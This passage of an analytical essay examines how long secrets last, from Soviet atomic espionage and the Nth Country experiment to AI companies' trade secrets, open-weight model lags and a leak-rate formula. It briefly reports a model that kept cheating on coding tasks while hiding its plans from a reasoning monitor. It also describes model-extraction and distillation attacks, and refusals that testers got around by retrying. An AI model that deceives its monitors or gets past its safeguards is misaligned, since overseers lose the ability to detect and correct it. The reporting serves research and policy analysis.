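Fuchs joined the Communist Party in Germany, fled to Britain when the Nazis took power, and came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the bomb with measurements and a detailed description in June 1945, a month before the first test. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He said the Soviet Union should not have to face a weapon that only others had. Greenglass supplied a sample of one component. Spies at other sites sent factory plans and tiny amounts of material. In all, the Soviet Union received about 10,000 pages.

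The Soviet government therefore had the design before anyone knew whether it worked. Yet the first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, more than four years after the American one, because the Soviets still had to turn the design into a bomb. A developer that relies on a lead, like Company A with its planned eight-month pause, should care mostly about when a rival could have a working system, rather than when it could get the information.

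Hall's reports mattered largely because they repeated what Fuchs had said. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, says they supplemented and confirmed Fuchs's material. Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them a false design, and the leaders of the bomb programme had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed. A bomb design is one of Habryka's external secrets, which others can test, but this test requires years of plutonium production, so it was much easier to check Fuchs's reports against a second spy's.

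### How much time the Soviet Union saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. He thought espionage would have saved more time if Soviet leaders had given the spies' reports more attention during the war. He also pointed out that the reports were useful because Soviet physicists were already good enough to understand them.

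Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked and rechecked the stolen data and adapted it to their own materials, which took a lot of work. But he accepts that the stolen data "surely saved much uncertainty".

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design laboratory, took a similar view. The sociologist MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that, according to Khariton, Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the number of experiments, and his staff had to repeat all the calculations. When Khariton first asked for 70 people, someone asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He had an interest in defending his colleagues' share of the credit, but his account fits the size of the programme.

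Khariton could be right about the experiments and Holloway about the years saved. Suppose there are four possible routes to a bomb, each takes a year to try, and only one works. A team that tries them in random order will take 2.5 years on average and four at most. If a spy names the right route, the team takes one year, but it still has to do every experiment on that route. The Americans had paid to pursue several routes at once, which the Soviet Union could not afford.

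Holloway's figure is an informed judgement, and no one has a model that would confirm it. Still, checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so spying probably saves some time. Removing uncertainty also has value beyond the average time saved, because it rules out the worst case, which in the example is spending three years on routes that fail.

### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an official account of the project, now called the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry Smyth. Some officials felt that citizens of a democracy should know about such an important weapon, and many assumed that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. Groves, who was famous for his concern with security, approved the report for a more practical reason. Tens of thousands of former employees were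 about to go home and talk to journalists. An official account would show them what they could say, and the government could choose what to leave out.

Gordin says the argument that followed was about which information helps a rival. Groves wanted above all to protect the most advanced technical details. His critics thought the general outline of the American programme would save the Soviet Union more time. Gordin judges that in the late 1940s the critics were "more right than wrong". Soviet planners used the report as a guide to uranium enrichment methods and a checklist of problems to solve. They could also draw conclusions from what it left out, much as Flerov had from the missing journal papers.

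The Soviet government could give the Smyth Report to everyone, including the thousands of engineers who had to learn a new industry from scratch. This was an advantage over anything Fuchs could send, because showing a stolen document to many people could expose the source. The government limited the spies' material to a small circle.

Gordin's verdict is hard to separate from the espionage, though. The Soviet Union had the outline from Smyth and many of the missing details from its spies, and neither Groves nor his critics knew about the spies. A country with the outline alone would have gained less. The dispute is still a warning to safety groups about what they count as harmless. A talk that mentions which three approaches a group tried and which one it kept may save a listener two years of work, even if it contains no technical detail.

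### Knowing that it works

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important part of the outline, that an atomic bomb works. This was far from obvious before 1945. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, describes how slowly even the United States became convinced. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, set up three successive scientific committees to study the question. Only the third stated clearly that a bomb was feasible within a reasonable time, and Bush then went to President Roosevelt for approval.

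Seeing another country explode a bomb can give a government good reason to try to build one, even if it learns nothing about how. Suppose a government thinks a bomb would be worth five times what it costs to develop. If it puts the chance of success at 10%, the expected return is half the cost, and the government should spend its money elsewhere. After another country explodes one, it may raise its estimate to 80%, which makes the expected return four times the cost.

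The history roughly follows this pattern. According to MacKenzie, the German, French and Soviet governments were not convinced until 1945 that building an atomic bomb was feasible enough to justify American levels of spending. The Soviet Union then turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme, though fear of the United States also played a part. Many people in France thought that only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. Deep doubts about whether early hydrogen bomb designs could work had delayed the Americans. Three of the four countries that later moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the United States had.

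A company that sells access to an AI system can't hide what the system can do. A safety group that has found a way to detect when an AI is lying, however, can hide both the method and the fact that it has one. Announcing only the success can't be undone, and it would prompt other people to look for the method. That is welcome if the method only makes AI safer, but a dual-use method would stay secret for less time.

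### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the US government tested how much protection it still got from keeping bomb design secret. After France became the fourth country with a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", any government that might be next. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked two physicists with recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only published sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains declassified documents, has published what the government will release about the exercise.

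The laboratory let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They finished in about three years, after roughly three person-years of work. James Frank, a weapons designer at the laboratory, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

It is less clear how far this result extends. Nobody built the device. Two other Livermore scientists wrote a critique of the design, but reviewers removed most of it before releasing the document. The Nuclear Museum reports that some experts doubt the participants' confidence was justified. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have managed it, since the laboratory selected its staff strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also knew from the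 start that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of literature published since 1943.

The experiment also assumed that the imaginary country would supply the factories and several hundred workers, so it did not test whether the participants could have built the bomb. It showed that a few able people could probably recover the design, which is the part of the secret that can be written down. Frank made the same distinction when he presented the results to officials. He recalled the common postwar belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer.

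Livermore's early history illustrates the gap. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers were skilled and had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Dennis notes that their first two tests still failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device remained standing. The designers had deliberately tried something new, so inexperience was not the only cause.

### What documents leave out

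In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. In their view, if every designer stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost when the designers died, and a later government with all the documents would have to reinvent much of the craft.

Part of their evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the material was available. They also interviewed designers in the 1980s, who insisted that computer programs with up to a million lines of code could not replace judgement. According to Dennis, the United States had only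 about 50 people with this level of judgement at the height of the Cold War, and each had taken roughly ten years to train.

The rest of the evidence comes from countries that followed the United States.

| Programme | Help from earlier programmes | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | About 3 years (1942–1945) |
| Soviet Union | Stolen design | 4 years (1945–1949) |
| Britain | More than 20 Los Alamos veterans and a manual they wrote from memory | 5 years (1947–1952) |
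| France | No known design to copy | 5–6 years (1954–1960) |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, but no full design | About 9 years (1955–1964) |

Every follower took longer than the original, even those that tried to copy it. American officials have said that Pakistan later received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

However, Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it had people with first-hand experience, including Fuchs, and the Soviet Union had mainly documents. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, one would expect Britain to have been faster. But Britain gave its programme fewer resources and lower priority, and its veterans had not worked on every part of the bomb. MacKenzie concedes that urgency and resources affect how long a programme takes. So does the production of plutonium or uranium, which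 took most of the effort in every programme, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. He also admits that the designers he interviewed may have stressed judgement because they wanted to keep testing weapons.

Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to get it to work, but now laboratories buy a machine. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but will rarely stop it. That seems the right reading of the table. The need for practice gave the United States some of the four years, but it's impossible to say how many.

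### Is safety theory the hardest thing to hide?

AI safety research includes work of both kinds. A conceptual insight, such as an argument that a certain way of rewarding an AI will teach it to deceive its trainers, may fit on one page, and a competent reader can use it the same day. A procedure for training a large model to refuse dangerous requests, however, involves many choices about data, the order of training stages and the checks for side effects, and trying it out requires a lot of computing power. Someone who stole only the written description would be in much the same position as the Soviet designers who worked from Fuchs's report.

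This may mean that safety theory is among the hardest things to keep secret. Fuchs had to hand over sketches and measurements, and the people who received them then worked for four years, whereas a theorist could explain an insight over dinner and the listener could use it without a factory. If so, groups that do mostly theory have chosen to hide the kind of result that leaks most easily.

The argument is right about what happens after a leak, but it leaves out how likely a leak is. Theory needs few people. At the 1% leak rate used earlier, a team of ten theorists has about a 10% chance of a leak within a year, while 300 people working on a training procedure have a 95% chance. If a leaked insight gives a rival its full value and a leaked procedure only a quarter, the expected loss is 10% of the value for the theory and 24% for the procedure. Theory would be the greater risk only if a leaked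 procedure gave a rival less than about a tenth of its value.

A short result can also be hard to absorb. Herbert Simon's colleagues found Planck's formula over lunch because they already had the mathematics. A theorem stated in definitions that one small group invented may mean little to an outsider, who may not see that it is worth stealing. Researchers also have a sense of which problems are promising, and they rarely write it down. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2016 that doctoral students pick this up partly from an adviser's expression when they propose a problem. Livermore tried to keep that sort of hint from its three physicists.

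AI engineering is probably easier to steal than bomb engineering. Much of what an AI engineer knows ends up in code, and a computer will run stolen code without anyone skilled with their hands. The thief still needs chips, as bomb builders in the 1940s needed plutonium factories, and someone who can tell why a training run failed. A rival can hire that person. In the 1930s the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in Washington. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had published many papers on how its machines worked, but Tuve still brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

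So the claim holds for an insight that outsiders already have the training to use and can easily test. It is weak for theory that only its authors understand, which may be more likely to be lost than leaked. If five people share an unpublished framework and three of them leave the field, the other two may be unable to carry it on.

Because a difficult training procedure takes practice, a paper describing it leaves most of the work to be done. Publishing it therefore helps a careless developer less than the safety group may fear, but it also gives less help to a careful developer who wants to make a model safer. If the group wants its method to spread, it may have to send people, as Berkeley did with the cyclotron.

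## How long AI companies' technical secrets last

The easiest way to learn how a rival AI company works is often to hire one of its engineers. California, home to most of the leading American companies, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Engineers who leave are not allowed to take files or pass on trade secrets, but they still remember which experiments failed.

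Companies that suspect a competitor of hiring their staff to get their secrets may get little help from the courts. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired its staff to get confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI. She dismissed a revised version in June and did not let xAI file another. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking new hires about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

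The ruling shows that a company may be unable to prove where its secrets went, not that xAI's secrets stayed at xAI. By the time a company sues, the secret may be out anyway. Staff also move between companies in large numbers. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple, which sued it in July 2026 over secrets about consumer devices. If each had a 1% chance of bringing a secret, the chance that none did would be about 2%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports OpenAI's claim that a man who worked at OpenAI for six months took its device plans back to Apple. Apple had already said that OpenAI's claims lacked evidence.

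### Theft, accidents and copying

Copying files is easier to prove than using remembered knowledge. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began uploading confidential documents about its AI supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. Google discovered this about 19 months later, in December 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. A company that does not know about a theft will overestimate how long its secrets last.

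xAI has made similar claims against Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. As The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) describes the complaint, Li copied documents to a personal system on the day he received the last of about $7 million for his shares, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says he admitted it in writing, and that the documents could save a competitor years of work. But in the suit against OpenAI, the judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that its engineers knew he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

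Companies also give secrets away by accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct about 500,000 lines of source code. Developers copied the code within hours. Anthropic blamed a human error in packaging. The code showed how the company connects its model to tools and manages long tasks, but it did not contain the model's weights.

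A product can reveal technical details even when nobody makes a mistake. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical ambiguity, for less than $20 in queries. For each next word or word fragment, such a model scores every entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It computes the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of h numbers by a fixed matrix, which is the final layer, so score lists from different prompts can vary in at most h independent directions. The researchers collected score lists until new ones stopped adding directions, which showed that h was 1,024 for one model and 2,048 for the other. The leak was small because the rest of each model stayed hidden, and OpenAI then changed its service to make the attack harder.

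Outsiders usually learn more by asking what could have produced the result. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, using limited public information. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because others try harder once they know something can be done, as governments did to build nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

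Distillation, training one model on another's answers, lets a rival gain some of a model's ability without knowing the method behind it. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would produce material for training a model to reason.

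These are accusations by one company, Anthropic, which used them to argue for chip export controls it already supported. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the rivals gained. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. He thinks distillation can cut the computing a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. A developer must still run its own large-scale training by trial and error to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

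### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text much more fluently than earlier models. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training code and training text.

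But OpenAI published a paper that described the model's design and how to assemble its training text. The company had collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Outsiders only had to collect similar pages, write or borrow the code, and find the computing power, none of which required a new discovery.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied computer science at Brown University, did all of this with code adapted from another public model. They released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version on 22 August 2019 and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he had trained one too, but decided not to release it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere.

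OpenAI released larger versions in steps and the full model on 5 November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate how credible the model's texts were, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, hardly better than the 6.72 of the next largest. The original weights had stayed secret for almost nine months, but after August this did not help prevent misuse, because a spammer could use the copy from Brown just as well.

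GPT-2 is a weak test of whether AI secrets last, because OpenAI had published the hardest part. It shows that withholding weights delays others only briefly when the recipe is public and training is cheap. Training a leading model now costs far more than $50,000, so a published recipe would help fewer groups, but those would include the company's strongest competitors.

### o1 and R1

OpenAI hid much more when it released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question, but users saw only a summary. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to read the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable. It also said it hid the reasoning for the sake of user experience and competitive advantage.

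OpenAI published some clues about how it made o1. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It showed that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think, and it released several complete examples of the model's reasoning. It did not describe the algorithm, the practice problems or the rewards.

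Rivals therefore had to work out which kind of reinforcement learning produces long, useful reasoning. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that a second model had graded each step in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried versions of both ideas and could not get them to work well at scale. It succeeded with a simpler method. It gave its model mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check, had it make several attempts at each, and rewarded the correct ones.

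The training compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, the algorithm gives it the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the one right attempt scores 1 while the others score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model then becomes more likely to write text like the right attempt and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. With this method and no worked examples of reasoning, an early version's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

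DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper that explained the method, but did not release the training data or code. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, counts R1 as 4.3 months behind the o1 preview, because it reached several of the same test scores. DeepSeek had already put a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the o1 preview.

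OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, but said the web pages used to train the underlying model might include text written by OpenAI's systems. Even if OpenAI was right, distillation can't fully explain R1's success, because OpenAI's customers never saw its models' full reasoning and other groups soon got DeepSeek's method to work on small models.

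R1 also did not match o1 everywhere. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first capable open reasoning model but says it did not catch up on WeirdML, a private set of machine-learning tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the same jobs as the closed ones.

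It is hard to say when OpenAI's secret began. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Q*, and later that Q* became o1. If OpenAI had the essential idea by November 2023, the secret lasted at least 12 months before DeepSeek's preview. But DeepSeek had published its weighting formula in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it may have needed to learn only that this direction was worth a large investment.

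### How far behind open-weight models are

The best regular measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and put the lag at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Both figures are based on an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. If the best open model on 1 May is roughly level with the best closed model of 1 January but clearly worse than one released on 2 January, the lag on 1 May is four months. Epoch then averages the lags for all the days.

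Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch redraws its set of test results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. It treats an open model as having plausibly caught up, and the older closed model as no longer "clearly better", if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous to the open models. If Epoch instead requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the 2026 lag grows from four months to six.

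The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models* compares when closed and open models first passed each score on 17 tests. Open models were 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8–10 months behind on private tests. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. Part of the difference could be an artefact, since testers often protect private questions by running open models through outside providers, some of which run the models badly.

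The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model gets five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

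In the second test, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck due to poor planning as well as weak hacking skills. The gap had narrowed since most of 2025, when open models were 6–10 months behind on cyber tasks.

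That may have changed by October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 months |
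| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

All of these lags are shorter than the 12-month lead that Company A had in the earlier example. Company A would also have closer competitors than the developers of open models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model between 5 February and 5 March 2026, and their best scores on Epoch's index were 155.3, 156.6 and 157.7. That 2.4-point range is less than a third of the average 8-point gap between closed and open models, and well within the uncertainty of each score. If any of the three had an important secret that spring, it did not give the company a visible lead in its released models.

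### Why a lag is not a lifetime

A secret's lifetime starts when a company discovers it, but the lag runs from the release of one model to the release of another that performs about as well. Suppose a company finds a training method in January and releases a model trained with it in July, and a rival releases an equally good model in November. The lag is four months, although the company found the method ten months before the rival's release.

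The secret could have lasted almost any length of time. If an engineer took the method to the rival in March, it lasted two months, and the rival spent the next eight getting chips and training its model. If the rival worked out the method from the product in September, it lasted eight months. The rival may also have discovered the method independently or used a different one, in which case the original method was still secret in November. It could also still have been secret if the rival used distillation.

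Rivals' own discoveries probably explain much of why the lags are short. Ho assumes that even a rival that knows exactly what to do needs about three months for a training run. An average lag of four months then leaves one month after the first company's release to learn the method, find the data and fix whatever goes wrong. It seems more likely that rivals usually had most of what they needed before the release, whether from their own research, earlier publications or leaks.

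Unequal computing power distorts the comparison in the other direction, by making secrets seem to last longer than they do. Ho says that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A company with a tenth of the computing power may know a method and still take months longer to match a model built with it. Ho concludes that computing power matters more than secrets in determining who can compete for the lead.

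The lag also depends on who chooses to publish weights. Meta used to be a major source of open-weight models, but in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. If DeepSeek and Z.ai did the same, the measured lag would grow even though nobody had become better at keeping secrets.

### What outsiders have not caught up with

Some advances have taken much longer to match. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on WeirdML. OpenAI withheld details of the model's size, design, data and training method from its report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Within a few months, people outside OpenAI published what they claimed were its size and design, but OpenAI did not confirm them. Other developers could not have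 learned how to train a model well from its size alone.

The closed models of spring 2026 may be another example. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its estimate of 4–7 months could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. When the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models, and it could not complete the hardest levels of a test that requires working attacks on Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason, since a model trained to imitate another's answers may not learn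 what those answers don't cover.

The amount of computing that companies use for research is also evidence that they keep a good deal from one another. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing for experiments than for the final training of their models. If they could copy the leaders' methods, they would not need so many experiments. Khariton's staff likewise had to repeat the calculations for a bomb whose design they already had.

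Companies have become stricter about what they publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, under the new rules. The same newspaper reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

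A six-month embargo fits the measured lags fairly well. If rivals catch up in four to six months anyway, a company loses little by publishing a paper after six. The embargo would matter more for a result that nobody else was about to find, but a company would have trouble identifying such results.

Weights should be easier to protect than methods because they are so much larger. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the company limits the computers that store them to sending out 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them all. A page explaining a training method would take a few thousandths of a second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had started limiting outgoing traffic to protect its weights in this way.

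*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It defines five levels of security, the first meant to stop amateurs and the fifth meant to stop the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there might take about five years and help from governments. So a company may be able to keep its weights from a competitor or a criminal gang indefinitely, but a determined state could still steal them.

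The best-known leaks of model weights began with people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network.

A company can also keep a model unreleased. Rivals then can't query it, so they can't distil it, and they may not know what it can do. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release, and OpenAI could use it in the meantime. Epoch's measure of the lag leaves out such periods, and Epoch warns that it may understate the true gap because leading companies don't always release their best models. Withholding a model is a more promising way to gain time for safety work than hiding the methods behind a product already on sale. But the company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell, and outsiders who don't know the model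 exists can't check how the company uses it.

### What companies hold back about safety

Almost all of this evidence is about making AI more capable. No comparable measurement exists for safety findings, because nobody outside a company can count the papers it decides not to publish, and no index tracks when a second company learns to make its models safer.

According to the Financial Times, a DeepMind employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competitors such as GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind disputed the second account, saying that the company routinely publishes such findings after giving the other developer time to fix the problem. If the employee was right, DeepMind withheld these results to protect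 its reputation and its relations with a rival. Neither of the two reasons for keeping safety research secret, that results can be dual-use and that a company can use its lead to work on safety, would justify withholding them for those purposes.

Companies publish a good deal of safety research, including some that depends on secret material. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model reading another model's hidden reasoning could often catch it planning to cheat on a programming task. When OpenAI trained the cheating model to stop writing such plans, it often kept cheating but left the plans out of its reasoning. This gave every developer a reason not to train models to have innocent-looking thoughts. Outsiders couldn't have made the same observation on OpenAI's o1, because its reasoning was hidden, but they could study the reasoning of R1, which DeepSeek let everyone read.

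Secrecy about safety methods has a further disadvantage for a company that sells access to its models. If capability spreads through the product while safety methods stay inside the company, rivals will catch up on capability first. A distiller chooses which answers to collect and has little reason to collect refusals. Anthropic argues that distilled models are therefore unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, but tests of open models have also found weak safeguards. Those tests do not show that distillation is the cause. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

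That is a reason to publish methods for making models safer, but a finding about a specific weakness is different. In October 2026 Epoch reported an experiment on Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Using only the published changes, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A developer who repairs a flaw in an AI system therefore has a good reason to keep the repair secret until users have it. That may take only days or weeks, much less than most of the lags measured between companies.

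## Politics: who talks, who stays silent and who must be told

A company that hides the fix for a flaw until its users have it relies on everyone who knows about the flaw to keep quiet. So does anyone who hides a plan, a whole project or an embarrassing test result. Outsiders can't discover these things independently, in the way that other physicists could measure graphite. They find out only if an insider talks, or if they break in or notice traces. How long a political secret lasts therefore depends mostly on the leak rate, which is very hard to measure.

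### A formula for leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, made the best-known attempt. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, for instance that NASA faked the moon landings, would need too many people to stay silent for too long. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes's formula for the chance L that the secret is out after t years is

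L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so the part in square brackets is the chance of at least one leak that year. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of no leak in t years falls exponentially, as does the chance of no rediscovery.

The printed formula goes wrong if the number of people changes. For 5,000 conspirators who gradually die of old age, it gave a chance of exposure that peaked at 38% after 29 years and then fell, as if a secret that was already out could become secret again. Five weeks later Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication by t with a sum over time:

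L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds),

where N(s) is the number of people who know at time s. The chance of exposure can now only rise. If N stays the same, the two formulas agree, so his main results did not change.

Neither the correction nor the version in Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, fixed another problem. The part in square brackets is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, however many people know. Grimes calculated that a moon landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years. Multiplying the individual chances of keeping quiet instead, which gives L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), reduces that to under 1.8 years. The two methods give nearly the same result for small groups.

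Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting internet users' data under a programme called PRISM. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's forensic laboratory, revealed that its experts had given misleading evidence in court.

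| Secret | People who knew (Grimes's estimate) | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

For each case he assumed the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for p. He used the lowest value, 4.09 in a million, as a floor that favours the conspirators. The next table compares it with a rate of 1 in 100, about 2,400 times higher.

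| People who know | Leak rate per person per year | Out within 1 year, Grimes's formula | Out within 10 years, Grimes's formula | Out within 10 years, individual chances multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.09 in a million | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
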